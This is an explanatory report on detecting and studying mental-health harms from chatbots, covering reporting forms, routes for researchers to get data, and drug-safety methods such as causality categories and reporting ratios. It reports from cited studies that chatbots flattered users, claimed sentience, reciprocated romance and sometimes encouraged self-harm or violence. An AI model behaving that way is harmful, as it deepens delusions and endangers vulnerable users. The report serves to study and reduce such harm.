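Clinicians need their own version of the reporting form. They can supply a diagnosis, the dates of an admission and other likely causes, such as drugs or a change of medication. They may also have to leave out the patient's name. On the Human Line Project's form, a psychiatrist reporting on a patient would have to tick "Other" as their relationship to the person.

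### Why many harms never reach anyone

Most harmful effects of medicines go unreported, even though doctors have had official forms for decades, and chatbot users have much less to guide them. To report a harm, they have to recognise that the chatbot may have played a part, find somewhere to report it and believe someone will read the report. Hospitals could help with the first step. In the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied, 55 people had seen a health professional and 39 had been in hospital. If staff routinely asked about chatbot use and had a form to send, many such cases could reach a company or regulator without the family having to find a support group.

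The same case may also arrive several times. A mother, a psychiatrist and a lawyer might each report one man's breakdown, and a journalist might then write about it. Staff should link these reports using the account and the date of the event, but keep all of them, because the psychiatrist may know the diagnosis and the mother may have the chat. They also need to decide whether to count faults or people harmed, since one faulty update could harm 40 people. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the questions that nobody has settled, but a company can record both numbers.

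News coverage prompts people to report past events. The Rainforest Journalism Fund described a man in his forties who was sectioned, or detained for psychiatric treatment, after talking to the chatbot Grok. He found the Human Line Project only months later, when his new phone showed him an article about it. Another man joined after reading about Brooks in the *New York Times*. Futurism reported that the project had received just over 50 forms in its early days; by February 2026 it had 237 responses. More people had heard of the form by then, and perhaps more had come to harm, but it's impossible to tell from the total how much each contributed to the rise.

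A company can limit the confusion by plotting reports according to the date of the harm rather than the date of submission, and by asking people what prompted them to write. After a big news story, it will also need extra staff to read the reports, or a message about someone in immediate danger may wait behind hundreds about past harms.

Some victims can't report at all. People who are still deluded seldom see anything to report, and all eight recoveries that Morrin and colleagues recorded were in accounts from the affected people themselves. Children depend on adults to report for them, but only one of the 90 accounts from relatives and others concerned a minor, compared with 12 of the 95 accounts people gave of themselves. Parents may not have known about the chats, or may have gone to a lawyer instead.

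When a user has died, someone else has to find the evidence. Sophie Rottenberg's mother learned about her daughter's chatbot conversations months after Sophie's death, when Sophie's best friend visited and asked to look at her laptop. The conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages, NPR reported. If the friend hadn't asked, the family might never have known there was anything to report. Coroners could make such discoveries depend less on luck by routinely asking about chatbot use after a suicide, as they might ask about medication, and by telling the company soon enough for it to preserve the account.

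## Giving outside researchers access to the evidence

The best-known figures on how often chatbot users are in danger come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose the samples, wrote the definitions and decided what to publish. Outside researchers who want to check those figures, or study harms the companies haven't looked for, need their own evidence, which they can get in six main ways.

| Route | Who selects the sample | Are outcomes visible? | Who may block publication? |
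|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | Users who volunteer, and the researchers who recruit them | Partly, from what users or relatives report | Usually nobody, though a group that passes on the logs can set conditions |
| Joint study with a company | The company, or both partners | Only if the study also questions people | Depends on the contract, which may give the company a review |
| Testing from outside | The researchers, who write the conversations | No, because there is no real user | Nobody directly, but the company can close accounts or threaten to sue |
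| Health records | The health service, through whom it treats and what its staff write down | Yes, while the patient is in care | The authority that holds the records can limit what researchers describe |
| Access under EU law | The researchers, with a regulator's approval | Only if they appear in the company's data | Nobody, since researchers must commit to publishing |
| Lawsuit documents | Families and their lawyers | Yes, as the two sides describe them | A court, by sealing documents, or the parties, by settling early |

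### Chat logs that users donate

Moore and colleagues' March 2026 study of delusional spirals relied entirely on 391,562 messages donated by 19 people. Some of them answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists. Google's Gemini model did the labelling described earlier, using the researchers' 28 codes.

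The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another. They attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

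Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues present this only as a correlation. The chatbot's romantic declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked longer and prompted more declarations.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. After the 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or helped with self-harm 9.9% of the time, or in about seven cases. It did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which may be an error, since it matches the figure for discouragement. One of the 19 users died by suicide while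 messaging the chatbot.

These percentages describe people who had already come to harm. The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions, so they had nobody to compare the 19 with, and flattery might be just as common in the logs of people who stayed well. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model with a known flattery problem. The researchers had no diagnoses and knew the age and sex of only four participants, though journalists had corroborated some of the events in the logs. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and usage credits, and Google gave credits.

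Moore and colleagues therefore ask companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want the data to include borderline cases, where a user's behaviour was worrying but nobody reported harm. These cases could reveal early warning signs and would provide the missing comparison group. If 1,000 people had similar conversations and 20 of them ended up in hospital, researchers could look for differences between those 20 and the rest. Moore and colleagues also ask companies to publish the results of their safety experiments whatever the outcome.

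Larger donations are possible, but people drop out at each step. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses conversations from users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. Of 303 adults who answered a survey, 167 agreed to share their chats, and 130 supplied usable transcripts. The 173 people missing from the final sample may well have had more embarrassing conversations than those included.

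### The OpenAI and MIT studies

A company can study users who would never volunteer their chat logs to researchers. In early 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for cues such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support. No person read the conversations, and the team kept only the classifiers' labels.

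The researchers concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, whom they found by listing the 1,000 most active users each day. They followed about 6,000 of them for up to three months. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in over half their conversations. An average over all users would hide that small group. The researchers also collected 4,076 responses to a survey inside ChatGPT and could match some of them to the classifiers' labels. People who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their chats. But when such cues increased over time, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life was the cause.

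The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial, so it could test cause and effect. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

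In a month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Voice users did somewhat better than text users at the same level of use, but this advantage faded with heavy use. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the time spent on it, so the trial can't show that longer use caused the worse outcomes. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

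The trial was too small, and its participants' use too light, to measure serious harm. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, while some people in the delusional spirals study exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Rare events are also hard to detect among 981 people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be fewer than one person in the trial. Even if nobody in a group that size had a breakdown, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

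Staff from OpenAI and MIT co-wrote both papers. OpenAI supplied the accounts and platform data, so MIT could not have done the work alone, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis of 3 million conversations. But OpenAI released the classifier instructions, so others can apply the same categories to other logs.

### What followed

Researchers without a company partner have since filled one gap in the trial. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty of them. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group also saw others in person more often. Their general mood and well-being did not change measurably.

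Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result concerns ordinary use. They also had to be willing to stop using it for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to share records of how much they used ChatGPT, and 326 did so at the follow-up. An outside team can thus get some usage data from users without asking OpenAI.

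Following people for longer is harder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for the people missing from the follow-up, but such corrections can't show what happened to any individual.

OpenAI has followed the MIT work mostly with grants. It offered up to $2 million in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) and received more than 1,000 applications. In September 2026 it offered $5 million more for research on teenagers in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). OpenAI doesn't promise access to users' conversations in either call. Teams that win the 2026 grants must send OpenAI an update in early 2027 and a final report. OpenAI encourages them to publish but doesn't require it, so it could receive a worrying result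 that never becomes public. It could easily fix this by making publication a condition of the grant.

OpenAI shares usage data with economists. In June 2026, it invited proposals from researchers studying jobs, education and similar subjects, and offered them "privacy-safe" data under a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers control the design and analysis but must coordinate publication with OpenAI, which says it will never share conversations. A similar scheme for mental health would be useful even without conversations. Researchers could see, for example, how long people used ChatGPT each day before a reported breakdown.

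In August 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study Claude's usage data to answer their own questions, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. It released the aggregate results from each project.

For the Stanford project, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the researchers wrote the questions and tested them on 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Anthropic then ran its summarising tool, Clio, on 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai. The project was about how people work with the chatbot, not harm to them.

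Before sharing data, Anthropic removed the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies. That hardly matters for a study of work, but it could make a study of harm unreliable. Anthropic's researchers had found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 190 in a sample of about 250,000. Removing even 1% of the sample would take out about 2,500 conversations, which could include some of the worst cases. Partners who study harm should choose the exclusions themselves or at least get counts of what the company removed.

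### Testing a chatbot from outside

Researchers can avoid using people's private data by writing the user's messages themselves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 publications, including tests in which researchers gave chatbots descriptions of invented patients. The chatbots often replied inappropriately by clinical standards. Such tests are good for comparing companies, because researchers can send every chatbot the same messages, and for checking whether an update has fixed a fault.

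Tests with simulated users are weaker evidence about real use. Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that people pretending to be patients may behave differently from real ones. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, so testers should assess the whole course of conversation rather than a single reply. That takes more work. Tests run through an API may also lack the app's memory and safety filters.

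Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that some researchers complain they can't study a model's behaviour properly without its training data and its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that keeping the weights private helps prevent misuse. For studying harm to individual users, conversation records would probably be more useful than weights.

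A psychiatrist who tests an AI system by posing as a suicidal teenager and asking about methods may also break the terms of use and lose the account, and the company could in principle sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes two protections for good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researcher follows established rules for disclosing faults. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to take legal action over the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close the researcher's account.

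The main dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic had policies that protected some research, but both left that decision "at the sole discretion" of the company. A researcher whose results embarrass the company would have little assurance of protection. Companies also reasonably worry that anyone who wants dangerous information could claim to be testing. A university or another independent body could settle this by vetting testers beforehand and hearing disputes afterwards.

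OpenAI's researcher access programme reduces the cost of testing its models by providing free credits, but it does little about researchers' legal risk because they remain bound by OpenAI's usage policies. The application page has a note for safety researchers who have received a warning or lost access, so OpenAI evidently knows that this happens.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group widened the proposal. They asked companies to accept reports of every kind of AI fault, not only security holes, under rules that protect the people who report them. They also proposed a standard report form and a shared centre to pass each report to all the companies it concerns. FLARE-AI, the reporting form described earlier, puts part of this into practice, but it doesn't prevent companies from taking action against testers.

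### Looking in health records

Health records contain outcomes that chat logs lack. For a study published in 2026, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University and its hospital, searched the records of psychiatric services in one Danish region. The records included 10.7 million staff notes on 53,974 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

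The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that might help, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

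The regional authority waived the need for consent, as Danish law allows, so this study did not depend on volunteers. That removes the biggest bias in donated logs, but the study has another, because a case appears only if a patient mentioned a chatbot and a member of staff wrote it down. Reiter says data from health providers are probably the best way to get representative figures, and reports that fewer than 0.1% of patients were affected. The share is 0.07%, but it can't be used as a rate of harm because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots.

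Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He is probably right that many went unrecorded. But some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, and the researchers say they haven't shown that chatbots were the cause. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of them.

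The researchers never saw the conversations. They also couldn't describe individual cases, because readers might have recognised the patients, so nobody else can check their judgements. In a stronger study, researchers would invite each patient who uses a chatbot to add their chat log to the record. They could then compare the log with the dates of symptoms and treatment. If a patient was too ill to consent, researchers would have to ask again after the patient recovered.

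### Access under Article 40

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to company data. This route covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission has designated it or a service it belongs to.

Article 40 lets "vetted researchers" ask for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, show that they can keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU or how well a company is reducing them. The Act's list of such risks includes serious harm to physical and mental well-being, so a study of chatbots and delusions could qualify, but an investigation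 into one person's death would not.

Researchers apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, in the country where the company has its EU base, which for many American firms is Ireland. They can also apply through their own country's coordinator, which makes a first assessment. If the coordinator in the company's country approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides. Detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025.

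A separate part of Article 40 covers publicly visible data on a service, and nonprofit groups can use it too. That helps people who study public posts, but chatbot conversations are private. To get access to those conversations, researchers would have to show that they need the data and that the intrusion is proportionate. A request for records of flags, interventions and length of use would have a better chance than a request for full transcripts.

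This route's great advantage is that a regulator, not the company, approves the project, and the company can't block the publication of unwelcome results. But researchers still get only the data the company holds. To learn what happened to users, they would need further permission to question them or to link the data to health records.

### Documents from lawsuits

Lawsuits can expose evidence that users who donate their conversations don't have, such as the scores a company's classifiers gave those conversations or managers' emails about what to do. The Raine family's complaint, for instance, includes alleged flag counts for their son's messages. Courts can order a company to hand over such records, and researchers can read whatever becomes public.

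Which records from a lawsuit become public depends on the judge and the parties. A company may file records under seal, as OpenAI did with the Raine transcripts. If it settles early, its internal records may never be released. Because lawyers select the cases, court documents are more useful for learning how a company's safeguards worked in one case than how often they fail.

### Keeping intimate conversations private

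A shared chat log may reveal a user's illness, a crime or details of their sex life. Removing the user's name isn't enough to protect their identity, because a job, a town and a rare delusion can together identify someone. People whose stories have been in the news are even easier to recognise. The log may also describe a spouse or friend who never agreed to have it shared.

Researchers can reduce the risk through how they handle the text. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used models running on the researchers' own machines to analyse donated chats, so no AI company received them, and lightly paraphrased every quotation. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details before analysis, but sent messages to Google's Gemini for labelling. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) mostly used each company's own models to analyse that company's conversations, to avoid passing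 them to a competitor. Its researchers keep the logs on secure servers and will delete them within three years of finishing. Deletion protects the donors but prevents anyone from checking the analysis afterwards.

Company data is safer when researchers can submit queries but receive only totals. Anthropic's pilot worked roughly this way, with an extra privacy audit of everything it shared. Totals and summaries can still leak private details, as research on extracting them from Clio's summaries suggests. They also don't let anyone read a conversation closely enough to see how a delusion grew. A secure room or server where a few approved researchers can read transcripts but not copy them would suit that work better.

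Contracts can set conditions that technology can't enforce. Under the agreement between the Human Line Project and King's College London, Morrin and colleagues could use the 185 accounts only for that study, and no payment depended on what they found. Other researchers can ask for the coded data but need the approval of whoever controls it. A contract should also specify what researchers must do if they read that someone is in immediate danger. OpenAI requires applicants for its teen-related grants to explain what they would do in that situation.

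A non-disclosure agreement that protects users can also protect the company from criticism. A fair contract would give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out personal details or security risks, but would not let it change or delay the findings for any other reason. If the company and the researchers disagree about whether a passage identifies someone, an independent ethics board could decide.

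## Judging whether a chatbot caused the harm, with methods from drug safety

When someone has a breakdown after weeks of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have caused it, made it worse or played no part. Even a researcher who has both the chat log and the hospital record can't always tell which. Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty for more than half a century. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations, traces their methods to thalidomide, a medicine used in the late 1950s and early 1960s that caused severe birth defects. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme for countries to share reports of individual cases.

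Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. It is needed because a pre-sale trial with 3,000 patients will usually miss a harm that affects one person in 50,000.

### What makes a valid report

A valid report on a medicine needs a harmful event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Under the European Medicines Agency's current guideline, in force since March 2026, "identifiable" means only that a real person exists, so an age group, a sex or a set of initials is enough for the patient, and the reporter can stay anonymous. A username alone is not enough, and neither is a statement that "a few patients" fell ill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, issued its final version of the same international guideline in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Updated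 ICH Guidance for Postapproval Drug Safety Reporting*.

By this standard, a woman makes a valid report if she writes that her 34-year-old brother went into hospital with delusions after using a named chatbot, provided she knows about it first-hand. An anonymous post saying that the chatbot "drove several people mad" is only a lead to follow up. A company that learns only that a user has died normally doesn't have to submit a report, which excludes many coincidental deaths.

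Drug companies must also handle cases they learn about from the press and lawsuits, treating them as if someone had reported them unprompted. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to assess the Raine family's complaint as a possible case report as soon as it arrived, whatever the company's lawyers thought of the claims. Drug companies must also keep the reporter's own description of the event and record their opinion separately.

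The guideline's rule on company websites and apps would cause trouble if a regulator copied it for chatbots. Drug companies must regularly screen the sites and apps they run for adverse events, and the reporting deadline runs from when someone posts enough information there. A drug company might meet this duty by reading the comments on a product page, but a chatbot company would have to screen every conversation. Suicidal thoughts are a symptom and could count as an adverse event, so OpenAI might have to consider over a million users a week, by its own October 2025 estimate. A chatbot rule would need to start from outcomes, such as a suicide attempt or a hospital admission, and leave signs of distress to the company's own monitoring.

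### The 15-day deadline

Drug companies must report an event that is both serious and unexpected as soon as possible, and within 15 calendar days. The days are counted from "day zero", when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information for a valid report. If a support worker reads the sister's email on a Friday, that Friday is day zero, even if the safety team doesn't see the email for a month. If the company receives new medical information, it has another 15 days to send a follow-up report.

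The US rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, also requires the company to investigate promptly, note any failed attempts to learn more and keep its records for ten years. A distributor or another firm named on the label can meet its duty by sending serious cases within five days to the company that holds the approval. A similar arrangement would suit companion apps that run on another company's model, because the app's maker receives the complaints but the model's developer may be the only one able to fix the fault.

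An event is "unexpected" if the official product information doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. A death is normally unexpected unless the information warns that the reaction can be fatal. Chatbots have no equivalent document, so a regulator would have to treat every serious harm as unexpected or require companies to publish a list of known harms. A list would be better, provided listed harms still had to appear in regular reports. Otherwise a company could escape scrutiny by listing everything.

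Fifteen days is also too long for some chatbot faults. OpenAI began removing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, so a report filed on the last permitted day would have described a version that no longer existed. A regulator could keep the 15-day deadline for individual cases but require reports within two or three days when serious harm seems to come from a new release.

Under the US rule, submitting a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. Chatbot companies facing lawsuits would benefit from the same protection. Without it, their lawyers might well advise staff to write down as little as possible.

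### Assessing a single case

Once a case is on file, an assessor judges how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden publishes a widely used set of six categories for this judgment, developed with the national centres in the WHO programme. The chatbot cases in this table are invented.

| Category | What the drug case looks like | A possible chatbot case |
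|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it eases convincingly after the drug stops, and it is a specific, recognised effect. It returns on restarting, if that evidence is necessary | Probably none |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping | A man with no psychiatric history or drug use adopts a belief that first appears in the chatbot's replies. It fades after he stops, with no other treatment |
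| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but illness or another drug could also explain the event | A woman with bipolar disorder becomes manic during three weeks of nightly chats |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else offers a plausible explanation | A user with severe depression dies a year after asking for a recipe |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more information and may get it | A family reports a death, and the company is still looking for the account |
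| Unassessable | The information is inadequate or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | An account of a breakdown has no dates, and the user has deleted the chats |

Most drug cases are rated "possible" or "probable". UMC suggests starting with whichever seems closer, checking the case against its criteria, and moving up or down a category if it doesn't fit.

Judging whether a drug caused a harm depends heavily on two kinds of evidence. *Dechallenge* is what happens when the patient stops taking the drug, and *rechallenge* is what happens when they start again. The US reporting rule requires fields for both. A chatbot report form should also have fields for whether the person got better after they stopped using the chatbot and whether the trouble came back if they returned to it.

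A suicide can't provide either kind of evidence. OpenAI says that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, so an assessor using UMC's criteria would probably rate the chatbot's role in his death as "possible", even if everything his parents allege about its replies is true. That rating means that something else could also explain the death, and it leaves open whether the chatbot made an existing danger worse.

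The drug categories treat a patient's illness as a competing explanation for the harm, which is a weakness when they are applied to chatbots, because illness and a chatbot's replies may cause harm together. When a user proposes a false belief and the chatbot confirms it, which was the usual pattern in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, asking which of the two was responsible makes little sense.

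Unlike drug assessors, the assessor of a chatbot case has a written record of the exposure. The assessor may be able to learn from the log who first suggested a belief, whether the chatbot advised against telling a parent, or whether the user acted on its proposal an hour later. An assessor should therefore judge separately whether the replies were acceptable and how likely they were to have changed the outcome. The company can fix a dangerous reply based on the first judgement alone.

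UMC says its method can reduce disagreement between assessors. That would help with delusions, on which the clinicians who read the Human Line Project accounts agreed only moderately. But UMC also says the method can't prove that a drug caused an event or measure how much the drug contributed. A company that labels 40 cases "possible" therefore hasn't shown that its chatbot caused 40 harms, and it can't add the labels together to get a rate of harm.

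### Regular reports, signals and action

Less urgent cases go into periodic reports. In the United States, a company files these every three months for the first three years after approval, then once a year. Each report includes an analysis of the urgent cases from the same period and a history of what the company did in response, such as changing the label or starting a study. Many AI models are in use for less than three years, so a chatbot company would do better to start a new series of frequent reports with every major release.

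Regulators and companies search the accumulated reports for a *safety signal*. The European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX* defines this as information suggesting a new link between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". A signal is a reason to investigate, and many signals turn out to be false.

Identifying a signal usually takes more than one case, according to UMC's *Clinical assessment*. The centre first assesses the reports individually, then considers them together using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of considerations for judging cause. The criteria include whether the harm follows the exposure, whether greater exposure brings more harm, and whether different kinds of study produce consistent results. For chatbots, the evidence that greater exposure brings more harm is suggestive at best, because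 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial chose how long to use ChatGPT.

If the investigation supports the signal, the regulator can require a warning, restrict who may take the drug or remove it from sale. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines the evidence used to support each withdrawal. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if its company doesn't keep the required records or submit its reports. General-purpose chatbots don't need such approval, so a regulator would need another penalty to enforce a reporting duty.

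### How many cases go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for harmful reactions to medicines and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. A median of 94% had not been reported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

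Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, so local practice can make a large difference.

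Nobody knows whether chatbot harms are reported at the same rates as harms in medicine, so multiplying chatbot reports by a factor taken from medicine may give the wrong total. The middle half of the medical estimates implies that people report between 2% and 18% of harms. At those rates, the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project would represent about 1,000 to 9,000 people. Some of the accounts may also describe breakdowns that would have happened anyway.

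A health service could measure the reporting rate directly. If a search of health records like the Danish one found 38 patients, and only two of them had also reported the harm to a company or support group, the local reporting rate would be about 5%. Even a study this small would give a better estimate than the reporting rate for drug side effects.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Even when nobody knows how many cases went unreported, analysts can compare the share of reports about one product that mention an event with the share for other products. If people under-report every event and every product to the same degree, the missing reports don't distort the comparison.

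A common version of this comparison is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

ratio = (reports of the event ÷ all reports, for this product) / (reports of the event ÷ all reports, for the others)

Suppose a company has 1,000 reports about a new model, 30 of which mention delusions, and 2,000 about its other models, 20 of which mention delusions. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. Then a newspaper runs a story about a man who became deluded while using the new model. Forty people who had similar experiences with it months earlier read the story and send in reports. Now 70 of the new model's 1,040 reports mention delusions, and the ratio rises to about 6.7, although no new harm has occurred.

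The effect of publicity depends on what the story prompts people to report.

| What happens | New model | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 30 of 1,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 3.0 |
| 40 more reports of delusions on the new model | 70 of 1,040 | 20 of 2,000 | 6.7 |
| Reports of delusions double for every model | 60 of 1,030 | 40 of 2,020 | 2.9 |
| Reports of every kind double for the new model | 60 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 3.0 |

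General publicity about a product or a harm therefore distorts the ratio little, but publicity that links one product to one harm can make it useless. Newspaper coverage of chatbots usually makes such a link.

Statistical tests don't correct for reports prompted by the story. The 95% confidence interval around the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 5.3 before the story and from about 4.1 to 11 afterwards, so the signal looks stronger and more secure. Analysts can do better by setting aside the reports that the story prompted.

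The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains how to use such ratios. Analysts commonly investigate when the lower end of the confidence interval passes a threshold and there are enough reports. The agency advises against setting that threshold above 1, because a higher one could hide a real harm that raises the risk only modestly. Requiring more reports is a better way to reduce false alarms. In large international databases, analysing reports separately by group also finds more true signals with fewer false ones, and grouping by age or country has worked well.

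The method depends on comparing a product with a wide range of others, most of which don't cause the event. A chatbot company's database may contain reports only about its own models, which are similar to one another. If every model encouraged delusions equally, delusions might appear in 30 of 1,000 reports about the new model and 60 of 2,000 reports about the rest. The ratio would then be 1, and no signal would appear. An outside body that collected reports about many companies' chatbots, and about other kinds of app, would be more likely to detect a problem common to all chatbots.

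### Observed and expected deaths

Reports can't give a rate of harm, but a company that knows how many people use its product can compare the number of deaths among them with the number to expect anyway:

expected deaths = users × years of use × background rate

At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly the world average, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Altman's estimate that up to 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT causes suicides.

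The estimate of 72,000 expected deaths a year needs adjusting because chatbot users don't have the same mix of ages, sexes and countries as the world's population. Raising the background rate from 9 to 9.5 would add 4,000 deaths to the estimate. If the chatbot caused 700 deaths, they would be too few to detect given uncertainty of that size, and detection would be harder still if the chatbot had also persuaded some people not to kill themselves.

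A count of known deaths among users shows nothing about whether a chatbot caused them without a comparison. It can't show that the chatbot is safe, either. If a company expected 72,000 suicides among its users and has heard of 100, the difference reflects how rarely anyone tells the company about a death.

The comparison is more useful when researchers can trace the outcomes of a defined group. Suppose two million people each use a new voice feature for six months, a total of one million years of use. At the same background rate, 90 of them would die by suicide in that time. Researchers link the accounts to death registers and find 135 suicides, one and a half times as many, which chance alone would rarely produce.

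But lonely or depressed people may be more likely to use the feature. If voice users would have had a suicide rate of 13.5 per 100,000 without the feature, it did not cause the extra deaths. The researchers would need to compare voice users with people who had shown similar distress beforehand but did not have the feature. This is harder than looking up a national suicide rate, but a comparison with the national rate can't separate the feature's effect from the effect of the troubles that led people to use it.

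### How far the comparison with medicines holds

Chatbot companies have much better exposure records than drug makers. A drug maker knows how many packets it sold, but often not who took the pills, on which days or with what else. A chatbot company can usually see which account used which model, when, for how long and what the model wrote. It can count the users who had no trouble as well as those who complained, so it can calculate a rate instead of relying on a ratio of reports. But these records leave out use of competitors' chatbots, and people with several accounts may appear more than once.

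In other respects, chatbots are harder to study than drugs. Every tablet of a drug contains the same compound, but two people using the same model may have completely different conversations. Hours of use are a poor measure of dose, because ten hours of help with spreadsheets is not comparable to ten hours of praise for a delusion. An analyst would need to count particular kinds of reply, such as those confirming a false belief.

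A chatbot can also change while keeping the same name. A company may alter the model, its instructions or its memory features several times in a few months, and each change can start or end a problem. The European Medicines Agency notes that signals tend to become less reliable the longer a medicine has been on sale, so it may make sense to spend more effort on new products. Because chatbots change so often, much of the product is always new. Every report needs to record the version in use, including the instructions and safety filters around the model.

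People often turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot caused a later harm. A similar problem arises with antidepressants. People who take them have a higher suicide risk than people who don't, largely because of the illness that led them to take the drug. But a patient on antidepressants has usually seen a prescriber, who can record a diagnosis, warn about side effects and arrange another appointment. Chatbot users start on their own, and there may be no earlier record of their condition.

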